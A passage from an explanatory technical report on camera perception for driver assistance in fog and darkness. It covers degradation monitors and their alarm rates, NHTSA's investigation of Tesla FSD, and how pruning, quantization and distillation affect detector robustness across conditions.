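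The safe speed also depends on the object. In clear air, the grey car is 140 brightness steps darker than the fog, so 20% of its contrast is 28 steps. A paler car that is only 70 steps darker keeps a contrast of 28 steps up to 31 m, which permits about 15 m/s. A white car may barely differ from the fog except for its windows, tyres and lamps, and an exhaust pipe lying on the road covers very few pixels. A speed that is safe for every conceivable object would be close to zero, so the manufacturer has to decide which objects the restriction covers and estimate how often the vehicle will meet others.

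Finally, recall per frame doesn't measure how long a car remains undetected. A detector has 50% recall if it finds every car in every other frame, but also if it finds half of the cars in all frames and the other half in none. At 30 frames per second, the first pattern would delay braking by a thirtieth of a second, while the second would cause the vehicle to hit half of the cars. Real detectors are somewhere in between, but a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely because successive frames show the same car through the same fog.

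Even a short run of missed detections is dangerous for a vehicle driving at the permitted speed. If the first bounding box comes half a second late at 20.8 m/s, the vehicle needs another 10.4 m to stop. Braking at 5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 5 × 10.4), or about 10 m/s.

### Perception errors in simulated drives

Simulation can show how such errors affect the whole vehicle. Many simulators give the driving software a perfect list of the objects in view, so these errors never reach it. Rendering every image and running the real network on it takes too much computing power for a very large number of scenarios. Fei and colleagues at Volvo Cars, Zenseact and the Dutch research organisation TNO instead insert errors into the perfect list.

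They calculate the probability of each error with a Bayesian network, the same kind of model that Adee and colleagues used for lidar. Fog, distance, drops on the lens and sensor noise reduce contrast, which can make a vehicle disappear from the list. Blur from rain or hot air changes a vehicle's apparent size and therefore its estimated distance. The model also covers merging, in which the detector reports two vehicles as one, which can happen because detectors routinely delete a box that overlaps strongly with one with a higher confidence score. At every time step, a program draws errors according to these probabilities and applies them to the list, and the driver-assistance software reacts to the result.

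Fei and colleagues ran three scenarios, each with and without the errors:

| Scenario | Errors | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A stationary car ahead in darkness | the car disappears from the list for short periods | speed and braking hardly change |
| A moving car ahead in fog and rain | short misses; size and distance fluctuate | speed hardly changes, but acceleration becomes jerky |
| The car ahead moves out of the lane, with another in front of it | the two merge into one wide object that seems closer | the vehicle brakes without need and loses speed |

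The errors due to darkness, fog and rain had little effect on speed, so the software evidently copes with short gaps in detection. The only error that caused unnecessary braking came from the positions of two cars, not the weather, so a team that injected only weather errors would have missed it.

The study provides no such reassurance about long gaps. Fei and colleagues describe no link between errors at successive time steps. Without one, a run of 84 missed frames, like the one in the grey car's case, would hardly ever occur. They also didn't simulate a stationary car in fog. A team could make the test harder by measuring how long misses last on recorded drives in fog and injecting gaps of the same length.

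The probabilities come from physics, engineering assumptions and rules of thumb, and Fei and colleagues leave calibration against real sensors to future work. The results therefore indicate which errors this software can tolerate, but not how often those errors would occur. The paper also claims that injecting errors significantly improves the match between simulation and physical behaviour, but does not support this with a comparison against physical tests.

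### Separate limits for separate situations

One limit for all driving may be stricter than some situations need. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both at NVIDIA, looked for such differences between situations in Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion weights. It takes camera images and outputs a path and a written reason for it, such as a braking vehicle ahead. They ran the model on 1,996 recorded clips, first unaltered and then with each of eight changes to the images: four strengths of random noise, darkening, brightening and two densities of artificial fog.

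The noise had a standard deviation of 10, 30, 50 or 70 brightness steps. For each type of situation, Priyadershi and Frtunikj found the strongest noise at which the model's average path error stayed within 15% of its value on the unaltered clips. This limit was 50 steps for all clips together. The table gives the limits for the six situations with at least 30 clips.

| Situation | Clips | Noise limit | 95% interval | Severe deviations |
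|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30 to 70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30 to 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8% |

Four of the six situations met the criterion even at 70, the strongest noise in the experiment, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that the global limit of 50 is too strict for those four. They explain that traffic lights and crossing vehicles have high contrast and stand out even in a noisy image, whereas following a vehicle requires a continuous estimate of distance. In a seventh situation, nudging to the right, the limit was only 30, but this result is based on just seven clips.

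The idea is plausible, but the evidence for these particular limits is weak. All six intervals contain both 50 and 70, so the data don't clearly show that the limits differ between situations. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj recalculated the global limit without the unclassified clips, the average error at 70 was 2.214 m and the criterion allowed 2.209 m. An error half a centimetre smaller would have raised the global limit to 70 as well. The criterion is also more lenient where the model is already less accurate. A 15% increase in error is 37 cm at stop signals, where the error on unaltered clips is 2.47 m, but 20 cm in lane keeping, where it is 1.31 m.

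The finding about severity may be more useful. The altered images changed the model's written reason in 34% of all cases, and in those cases its path moved 5.3 times as far on average as in the others. Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted these larger deviations into six bands, and the last column of the table gives the share in the top two. The model tolerates strong noise at a stop signal, but confusing "stop" with "go" changes the path drastically. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore want the ODD to state both a noise limit and a share of severe deviations for each situation. A large deviation does not necessarily mean a crash, however, because the model predicted paths for recorded clips and did not control a vehicle.

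None of these noise limits can serve as a limit for fog. Fog most affected the stop-signal and passing situations, which had tolerated the strongest noise. A fog limit also needs a visibility in metres. *Lost in Fog* (2026), by the same researchers, equates its two fog settings, scattering coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7, with visibilities of about 500 m and 100 m. But visibility in the scattering model is inversely proportional to the coefficient, so if 0.3 corresponds to 500 m, 0.7 should correspond to about 214 m. For the illustrative detector with the stronger braking, the top speed would be 20.8 m/s at a visibility of 100 m and 31.5 m/s at 214 m.

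## Detecting poor visibility while driving

A rule that allows 20.8 m/s in fog with 100 m of visibility works only if the car can measure the visibility. The degradation monitor is the function that judges during driving whether perception has become too poor to rely on. If it raises an alarm, the car can slow down, hand control to the driver or stop.

### Measuring the image

One way to measure visibility is to use the scattering model from the fog calculations. The contrast between a white lane marking and the asphalt shrinks with distance by the factor exp(−βd), so we can calculate β from the contrast at two known distances. Suppose the marking is 60 brightness steps lighter than the asphalt at 20 m, and 33 steps lighter at 40 m. Then β = ln(60/33)/20, or about 0.03 per metre, and the visibility is about 3/β = 100 m.

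The result is in metres, so software can convert it into a speed limit, but it is sensitive to small errors. If the farther marking has fresher paint and differs from the asphalt by 36 steps, the estimate rises to 117 m, and the speed permitted with the illustrative detector rises from 20.8 to 22.7 m/s. Snow can cover the markings, and headlights illuminate near markings more than far ones. The estimate also covers only the first 40 m of air, and there may be denser fog beyond.

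Other monitors measure general image quality, such as sharpness or contrast (the spread of brightness values). These need no lane markings, but they can give false alarms, because a grey wall has little contrast even on a clear day. Many quality scores also predict how bad an image looks to a person rather than how badly it affects a detector.

### The detector's own uncertainty

A detector already produces confidence scores, so the simplest monitor raises an alarm when they fall. Some detectors also estimate the uncertainty in each box's position. Both signals require a box, so if the detector produces none for the grey car at 120 m, neither signal is available and the output is the same as on an empty road in clear air. Pixel labelling avoids this problem because every pixel gets a label, but in the ACDC tests at night, DeepLabv3+'s confidence values did not help find the indiscernible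 areas.

### Comparing the camera with another sensor

If the radar detects a strong echo 120 m ahead in the lane and the camera detects nothing, one of the two is wrong. If this keeps happening with echoes that later turn out to be vehicles, the camera has probably lost range. The car can also compare the distances at which each sensor first detects vehicles that the car passes. A camera that usually detects cars at 150 m but detected the last five at about 50 m is evidently impaired.

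This comparison tests whether the detector finds vehicles, which is what matters, but it only works when there are vehicles to find. On an empty motorway at night, the grey car may be the first object in ten minutes. The second sensor also has weaknesses. Fog scatters a lidar's light too, and radar echoes can come from bridges and signs. Developers also have to program the comparison. The road sweeper with leaves on its camera had two lidars but no effective way to tell that the camera was blocked.

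### A learned measure of degradation

A monitor can also learn what degraded images look like. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss et al., 2026) adds a small network to an object detector. This network uses features from several of the detector's layers to turn each image into a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in an abstract space.

Training arranges these directions by image damage rather than content. A program applies the same random chain of blur, noise or compression to two different photographs, such as one of a kitchen and one of a street. The training then moves their vectors closer together and moves the vectors of images with different damage further apart. The program also shrinks and re-enlarges some degraded images, which makes the task harder because the network must distinguish these slightly more damaged copies from the originals.

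The degradation score of an image is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its vector and the average vector of clean images. The score is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0.5 when they are 60° apart. Engineers use clean images to choose a threshold, for instance a score that only 5% of them exceed. Training needs no examples of missed objects, and the detector stays unchanged.

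Becker and colleagues measured how well the score separates clean from degraded images with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen degraded image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A coin toss gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. The table shows results in per cent for everyday photographs with a mixture of artificial corruptions at three of the five severity levels:

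| Monitor | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of brightness values | 54.6 | 57.2 | 59.7 |
| BRISQUE, a standard image-quality score | 74.7 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
| Confidence of the top three boxes | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |
| Unusual activity in the detector's layers | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| Classifier trained to tell clean from degraded | 85.4 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| Degradation manifold | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |

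Confidence is barely better than chance at level 1. The manifold performs best at every level, but the plain classifier comes close at the lower ones. The classifier used the same detector features and degraded training images, so most of the manifold's lead over the other monitors seems to come from training on degraded images. The manifold's arrangement of the vectors adds about three points at level 1 and seven at level 5.

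Real weather is harder. For this test the researchers compared clear and adverse images from three driving datasets, with and without artificial weather in the monitor's training:

| Real condition | Dataset | AUROC without weather training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | Seeing Through Fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Dense fog | DSERT-RoLL | 91.0 | 97.3 |
| Heavy rain | Seeing Through Fog | 78.8 | 86.7 |
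| Heavy rain | BDD100K | 65.0 | 88.5 |
| Heavy rain | DSERT-RoLL | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| Heavy snow | Seeing Through Fog | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Heavy snow | DSERT-RoLL | 85.3 | 95.3 |
| Light rain | DSERT-RoLL | 60.3 | 77.6 |
| Light snow | DSERT-RoLL | 51.3 | 81.0 |

Scores on artificial fog were about 99% at every level, even without weather in the training data, so a test on artificial fog alone would have been far too optimistic. The results for real weather may also be optimistic, because ambiguous rain images, such as those with a wet road but no visible rain, were removed by hand. A car driving into worsening weather passes through these ambiguous stages.

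The tests on real images did not include night. On photographs that were only darkened digitally, this monitor's score was no better than chance at the first four levels of darkening and reached 98% only at the fifth. Real night images might be easier to recognise because they also contain photon noise, which the monitor detects very well. This would need testing, because night was the worst condition for every detector tested on ACDC.

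A high score also doesn't mean that the detector is failing. Across 24 kinds of artificial damage at five severity levels, the kinds that were easiest to recognise tended to lower mAP most, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but the linear correlation was only 0.41. For most of the 19 corruptions in a second set, the average score didn't rise steadily with severity. Becker and colleagues therefore call the score a warning signal rather than a prediction of failure. This is a drawback for setting the speed limit, because lowering it as visibility worsens requires a measure that falls steadily with visibility.

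### Missed alarms, false alarms and warning time

A missed alarm occurs when perception is too poor to rely on but the monitor raises no alarm. A false alarm occurs when the monitor raises an alarm although perception is good enough. An alarm in thin fog is false if the detector still finds every car in time. Counting missed and false alarms by whether images are foggy or clear is therefore only approximate.

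Lowering the threshold reduces the number of foggy images missed but flags more clear ones by mistake, and AUROC alone doesn't show how large these errors are at a given threshold. The two dense-fog results after weather training were AUROCs of 81.5% and 97.3%. If the scores of clear and foggy images follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that 5% of clear images exceed would miss about 65% of foggy images at the lower AUROC and about 14% at the higher one.

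Even a low false-alarm rate can make most of a monitor's alarms false, because most driving takes place in good visibility. In 10,000 minutes of driving, 100 of them in fog, a monitor that raises an alarm in 90% of the foggy minutes and 5% of the clear ones produces 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of its alarms are correct, so drivers soon learn to ignore it.

Alarms based on single frames are even less reliable. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1% per frame produces 18 false alarms a minute. A designer can require, say, 45 flagged frames among the last 60 before raising an alarm, which removes isolated errors but delays every alarm by at least 1.5 seconds.

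That delay shortens the warning time, which is the time between the alarm and when the car would reach the hazard. Suppose the grey car stands 300 m inside a fog bank and the approaching car keeps driving at 25 m/s. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking covers 37.5 m before braking and, at 5 m/s², another 62.5 m while stopping. The driver therefore needs 100 m, or 4 seconds of warning at 25 m/s. The approaching car would reach the grey car 12 seconds after entering the fog, so the alarm has to come within the first 8 seconds. A driver who is looking at a phone and takes 3 seconds to start braking needs 5.5 seconds of warning.

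If the grey car is only 80 m inside the fog, an alarm at the edge of the fog leaves 3.2 seconds, which is too short even for the attentive driver. To warn in time, the monitor would have to detect the fog bank from outside. Tests that score each image separately, including those of the degradation manifold, can't show whether a monitor does this.

### When the monitor fails with the detector

A monitor that uses the same camera as the detector can still work when the detector fails. Fog removes information the detector needs, but it also makes the image visibly hazy, and the monitor only has to recognise the haze. The dangerous cases are those where the detector fails and the image shows no sign of the cause that the monitor can recognise.

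A drop on the windscreen may hide a car but leave the rest of the image sharp, so a visibility score for the whole image hardly changes. If the camera freezes on a clear frame of an empty road, both the visibility monitor and the detector keep receiving that frame. The monitor is even less likely to help when the detector misses a white car at noon, because the image isn't degraded at all.

A detector and its monitor can also fail together because they share parts of the network. Training a detector favors features that stay the same when the light or weather changes, but a monitor needs features that react to these changes. Becker and colleagues mention this conflict as a reason for training their monitor on a separate branch. The monitor still uses the detector's features, however, and if the training data for both contained no low sun in fog, both may respond to it incorrectly.

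Suppose a car encounters 1,000 stationary vehicles in fog. The detector reports 100 of them too late, and the monitor gives no warning in 100 encounters. If the two kinds of failure were independent, they would coincide in about 10 encounters. If low sun behind the fog tends to cause both, they might coincide in 60. The monitor misses 10% of the foggy encounters in either case, so a team can't use that rate to distinguish the two cases. The team has to count how often the monitor gave no warning in the encounters where the detector failed.

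### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns a monitor for poor visibility. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a car with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash, the car killed a pedestrian. When the first stage ended on 18 March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal.

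Tesla introduced its degradation detection system when it began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021. According to NHTSA, the system in the crashes under review did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. A monitor that reacts this late may pass a test on single images, but it gives the driver almost no warning time. In further crashes, the monitor failed and FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

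Investigators can't calculate the rate of missed alarms from these crashes because they see mainly the monitor's failures. When it warns a driver in time, there is usually no crash to report. The investigators' crash count may also be too low, because Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly.

Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Its analysis concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla apparently expected no effect in the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, but it was concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles and added six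 recent incidents for study. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) explains that NHTSA has to complete this step before it can seek a recall.

FSD is supervised driver assistance, and the defect is still only an allegation. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, and it notes that wipers and headlights may clear general rain and darkness. The nine crashes are therefore not a full count of the effects of bad weather and darkness on FSD. For example, a crash on an ordinary dark road would not automatically be included, even if the camera missed a pedestrian.

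### The questions of July 2026

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. For conditions that vary in strength, it also asked for the corresponding visibility or fog density. An engineer could use those figures to calculate a safe speed for each fog density.

The agency also asks about the monitor itself, including how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity once it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it disengages. Together, these intervals show how much warning time the driver has. The agency also asks Tesla for counts of correct, false and missed alarms for two versions of the monitor, and for any trade-offs it observed when it reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

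In one request, NHTSA asks why the "FSD Degraded" alert changed from red to yellow and lost its chime in 2024, and whether any tests measured how the change affected drivers' reactions. A quieter alert might have annoyed drivers less if false alarms were common, but a driver who is looking away will hardly notice a yellow message without a chime.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about photon counting and false braking. The deadline for the questions about detection distances, alert times and alarm counts remained 12 August. As of late 2026, Tesla had not publicly released these figures, and no recall or end to the investigation had been reported.

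Tesla says publicly that FSD needs active supervision and that its cameras are becoming good enough. In April 2025 it claimed a breakthrough called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates degradation from glare. The term probably means that the network receives the sensor's raw brightness values, before software compresses them into an image for people to view. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, the test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

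Raw values could well help with glare, as long as the pixels haven't reached their maximum. They would help less in fog. At 120 m, the grey car in the fog example differs from its background by four steps out of 256. On a scale with 4,096 steps, the difference would be about 60. The finer scale would remove rounding errors but not the photon noise or the scattered light.

Tesla CEO Elon Musk has acknowledged that the company's cameras work less well in the dark, particularly for spotting small animals, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. Version 15 of FSD is supposed to adapt better to bad weather. But the same update makes attention monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles, Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* reports, and less attentive drivers need a longer warning time.

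A warning about poor visibility is useless in a car without a driver. Tesla's robotaxi, the Cybercab, normally has no steering wheel or pedals. According to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*, a guide for emergency crews lists moderate rain, fog or snow among the car's operating conditions. The car itself would have to detect when moderate fog becomes dense, and then slow down or stop.

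### Camera alone or camera with radar

Fog droplets scatter visible light strongly but hardly affect a radar's millimetre waves. Radar also measures distance and speed directly, and darkness hardly affected it in the Euro NCAP experiments. A radar can therefore detect some of the cars the camera misses and serve as an independent check on the camera.

Musk argues against radar on the grounds that ordinary radar adds more noise than information. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* recounts his messages to the site's editor, in which he wrote that safety would be "higher with pure vision than vision+radar". He also conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that such radars have been widely available for years. It also mentions reports that Tesla's engineers had tried to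 dissuade Musk from removing the radar.

His argument isn't absurd. To a radar that can't measure height well, a stationary car looks much like a bridge or a sign, so software often ignores stationary echoes to avoid braking for them. That would discard the grey car as well. Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose the camera misses 10% of stationary cars in fog and causes one false braking per 100,000 km, while the radar misses 5% and would cause three. If their errors are independent, the results are:

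| Rule for braking | Stationary cars missed | False braking per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| The camera decides alone | 10% | 1 |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.5% | 4 |
| Both sensors must agree | 14.5% | almost 0 |

Under the last rule, adding a radar makes the car miss more obstacles. Under the second rule, it misses far fewer obstacles but brakes without cause four times as often. Better radar resolution weakens Musk's objection because it reduces the false echoes that lead engineers to choose the last rule.

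A more modest use of radar is to slow the car when radar and camera disagree, without triggering an emergency stop. A false echo would then delay the driver slightly, while a real one would give the camera a chance to detect the other car while there is still room to brake. Radar can't detect the color of a traffic light or a painted lane marking, so a car with radar still needs a monitor for its camera.

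Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has now requested the test records and communications behind it. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly shows radar detecting situations that cameras miss. But only the title is public, so readers can't tell how often radar helped or how often it made the car brake unnecessarily for a bridge.

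## How compressed and distilled networks perform across conditions

Engineers often shrink a trained network to fit the vehicle's computer, and they commonly judge the smaller network by its average accuracy on ordinary test images. But a detection range measured in fog applies only to the exact weights tested. If the smaller network first detects the grey car at 48 m instead of 54 m, a speed limit based on the old range is too high, even if average accuracy has barely changed.

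### Why vehicle computers need smaller networks

The cost of a vehicle limits the memory, power and cooling of its computer, as Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) point out in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*. Moving data can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. In a network with 500 million weights, each stored as a 32-bit (4-byte) number, the weights occupy 2 GB. This is far more than fits into the fast memory on the processor, so the processor has to fetch them again for every image. At 30 images a second, it has to move 60 GB every second. Storing each weight in one byte reduces this to 15 GB.

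Elon Musk puts the effective memory bandwidth of the Hardware 3 computer in Tesla's older cars at about one-eighth of its successor's, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). Tesla had planned for one-third, and Musk blames the shortfall on a bug in the chip. He had already admitted that Hardware 3 would never run FSD without supervision.

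Processing time is also limited, since a camera that delivers 30 images a second leaves only 33 ms for each. Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, ran five sizes of the detector YOLO12 on a desktop graphics card. The largest needed 61 ms per image with 32-bit numbers and 18 ms with 16-bit numbers.

### Pruning

Pruning deletes weights, usually by setting them to zero. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. If a unit has weights of 0.8, −0.5, 0.05 and −0.02, pruning half of them deletes 0.05 and −0.02. Further training then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

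Unstructured pruning deletes scattered individual weights by setting them to zero. An ordinary processor still multiplies by the zeros, so the network runs faster only on special hardware, as Cygert and Czyżewski (2021) note in *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection*. Structured pruning deletes whole filters, the groups of weights that search an image for one pattern. This makes the network faster on any chip, but a deleted filter may contain useful weights as well as useless ones.

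Cygert and Czyżewski prune gradually during training. If the target is to delete a share S of the weights, the share deleted after a fraction u of the pruning period is

S·(1 − (1 − u)³).

If the target is to delete 80% of the weights, the program has deleted 70% by the halfway point. It removes the remaining 10 percentage points slowly, when each deletion is more likely to harm the network's performance.

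### Quantization

Quantization replaces finely graded numbers with a small set of integers. With 8 bits there are 256 of them, and a value x becomes

q = clip(round(x/s) + z, 0, 255).

Here s is the step size, z is the integer that represents zero, and "clip" changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 255 to 255. Suppose a layer's values run from −1.0 to 4.1. Dividing this range into 255 steps gives s = 0.02, and z is 50. The value 0.731 is 36.55 steps, which rounds to 37, and adding z gives 87, which the computer stores. Converting back gives (87 − 50) × 0.02 = 0.74, an error of 0.009. A value of 5.0 would become 300, so the computer stores 255, which converts back to 4.1.

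In post-training quantization, engineers run calibration images through a finished network and set the scale s and zero point z from the values they observe. Too narrow a range clips the largest values, but widening it makes the steps coarser. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the network can adapt to it. INT8 is the 8-bit integer format, and FP16 and FP32 are the 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point formats.

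Calibration sets can be very small. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) describes one with 1,024 driving images, and *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes one with 256 simulator frames. *FQ-PETR* (2025) uses 32 random training images for a network that locates objects in 3D from several cameras. If 1% of the training images show fog, a random sample of 32 has about a 72% chance (0.99³²) of containing no fog images.

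How much accuracy a network loses to quantization also depends on its design. In *FQ-PETR*, 8-bit quantization lowered the network's mAP by up to 11.97% with the original encoding of each pixel's viewing direction, but by 1.42% with a redesigned encoding. *FQ-PETR* uses one step size for each array of numbers, so a few very large values in an array make the steps coarse for all the others.

### Distillation

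Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. *Domain Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Driving Scene Semantic Segmentation* (Kothandaraman, Nambiar and Mittal, 2020) credits Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues with the idea that a teacher's probabilities contain more information than a label does. If the teacher gives "truck" 12% and "background" 2% for an object labelled "car", the student can also learn that this car looks somewhat like a truck.

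Before a network outputs probabilities, it has a raw score for each class. Dividing these scores by a number T, the temperature, softens the probabilities and makes the small ones easier to learn from. Suppose the teacher's raw scores for car, truck and background are 4, 2 and 0, and the student's are 3, 2.5 and 0:

| | Car | Truck | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, T = 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
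| Student, T = 1 | 60.4% | 36.6% | 3.0% |
| Teacher, T = 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Student, T = 2 | 50.0% | 38.9% | 11.1% |

The usual loss mixes the true label with the teacher's softened output:

L = (1 − α)·H + α·T²·K.

H is the student's error on the true label, −ln(0.604), or about 0.50. K measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the sum over the classes of p·ln(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's, which is 0.058 here. Softening weakens the training signal, and the factor T² compensates for this. With T = 2 and equal weight on both parts (α = 0.5), the loss is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 4 × 0.058, or about 0.37. Training then adjusts the student's weights to lower the loss. Some methods also compare the two networks' internal features.

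### Why the losses may be uneven

All three techniques could plausibly harm performance more in fog than in clear air. The following explanations are hypotheses, and the experiments support some much more strongly than others.

Pruning may remove weights that the network needs for rare conditions. If few training images show fog, training rarely adjusts the weights that help only in fog, and they may stay small. For example, a weight of 0.05 might multiply a feature whose value is about 0.1 in clear images and 20 in foggy ones. The weight then contributes 0.005 in clear images and 1.0 in foggy ones, but magnitude pruning decides whether to remove it based only on its size of 0.05.

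Quantization may erase faint signals. In the example above, a unit responds to a car's outline in clear air with a value of 2.0, or 100 steps. In fog with 100 m of visibility, a car 100 m away keeps 5% of its contrast. If the response shrinks in proportion, it falls to 0.1, or five steps. With 4 bits there are only 16 levels, spaced 0.34 apart, so 0.1 rounds to zero. Real networks often rescale their values between layers, which could protect the signal. Rounding also does little harm where camera noise is larger than a step.

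A student network may match its teacher only on the kinds of images it trains on. If the distillation set contains no fog, the loss does not directly penalise differences between the student and the teacher in fog. The student may still learn some of the teacher's behaviour in fog, because the features that help it detect a distant car in clear air may also help it detect a nearer one in fog.

### How an average hides the loss

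Suppose a test set contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are in fog. The original network finds 9,000 objects, including 80 of those in fog. After compression, it finds only 60 of the objects in fog but as many of the others as before. Recall in fog falls from 80% to 60%, and the number of missed objects in fog doubles. Overall recall falls only from 90.0% to 89.8%, a drop that most teams would attribute to chance.

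If 1% of the objects a car encounters are in fog, the average correctly shows how many more objects the network misses overall. But it doesn't show that all the extra misses happen in fog, where a human driver is also likely to see the obstacle late.

*MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for the speed of vehicle computers, accepts a quantized network if it keeps at least 99% of the original's accuracy. It bases this limit partly on feasibility, since published results for two quantized driving networks lay between 99% and 99.9%. If the rule were applied to recall in the example, a network that missed all 100 objects in fog would pass, because it would still detect 8,920 objects, or 99.1% of the original's 9,000.

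### Early studies that seem to disagree

According to Irfan and colleagues, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) found that networks of very different sizes can have similar overall scores but differ a lot on a small subset of inputs. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein et al., 2021) reported that the amount of pruning a network tolerates varies by task, and that ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to it. However, *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer et al., 2021) found that compression can make a network more robust to unfamiliar images.

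These results are compatible if the effect depends on how engineers compress the network. Diffenderfer and colleagues succeeded with methods that search for a good small network inside a large one, whereas the usual pruning of small weights did worse. The amount of pruning also matters, because light pruning can keep a network from memorising its training images, as other constraints do, while heavy pruning leaves too little capacity.

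The choice of measure can also change which detector appears more robust. A compressed detector that starts from a lower score may lose a smaller share of that score in bad weather. It would then look more robust, as Faster R-CNN does on the robustness index, but could still be worse in every condition.

A recent benchmark suggests that quantization may not consistently help or hurt a network's robustness to degraded images. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) quantized 26 crowd-counting networks and tested them on images with 23 kinds of artificial damage, including rain, snow, haze and low light. Across 104 combinations of network and dataset, INT8 reduced the share of accuracy lost to the damage in 60 cases and increased it in 44, which is within the range of chance. The individual changes under INT8 were not small, with a median of 1.91 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for FP16.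 Haze was among the kinds of damage for which INT8 made the most difference. An engineer can't predict from these results whether quantization will help or hurt a particular detector in haze.

### Pruned detectors by day and by night

Cygert and Czyżewski provide a rare comparison of pruned detectors in a real adverse condition. They trained Faster R-CNN on daytime street scenes from European cities and tested it by day and by night, with different shares of its filters removed. They trained every version five times and averaged the results. They then repeated the experiment with augmentation, which means that a program randomly changed the colours of the training images, blurred them or added noise. The table shows mAP in per cent and how much of the unpruned network's score each version lost:

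| Filters removed | Augmentation | Day | Night | Loss by day | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 46.8 | 39.2 | | |
| 30% | no | 45.7 | 38.2 | 2% | 3% |
| 50% | no | 44.4 | 36.3 | 5% | 7% |
| 70% | no | 43.1 | 34.0 | 8% | 13% |
| none | yes | 45.6 | 41.9 | | |
| 50% | yes | 43.3 | 39.3 | 5% | 6% |
| 70% | yes | 41.8 | 38.1 | 8% | 9% |

In Cygert and Czyżewski's tests without augmentation, the heavily pruned network lost much more of its score at night than by day. Augmentation nearly removed this difference. They call the day and night decreases comparable, which is fair for light pruning. Unstructured pruning lowered the score less, and deleting half of the individual weights even raised the night score slightly, from 39.2% to 39.6%, a small example of the effect Diffenderfer and colleagues describe.

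Artificial weather, a group that includes snow, fog and changes in contrast, produced a larger gap. Without augmentation, a network with 70% of its filters removed lost 6% of its mAP on clean images and 42% on images with artificial weather. With augmentation, the losses were 12% and 14%. Noise was the exception, as the pruned network lost 47% of its score on noisy images even though it had trained on such images. This suggests that pruned networks may perform poorly at night, when photon noise is hard to avoid.

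None of this shows what happens to knowledge about bad weather that a network already has, because these networks had never trained on night images. The results for rare classes of objects are a better test of the rare-case hypothesis. For American street scenes from BDD100K, the next table combines the number of labelled examples, from *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, with the share of average precision that Faster R-CNN lost when Cygert and Czyżewski removed 70% of its filters:

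| Class | Labelled examples | Loss after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 714,000 | 5% |
| Pedestrians | 91,000 | 16% |
| Bicycles | 7,000 | 26% |
| Riders | 5,000 | 25% |
| Motorcycles | 3,000 | 31% |

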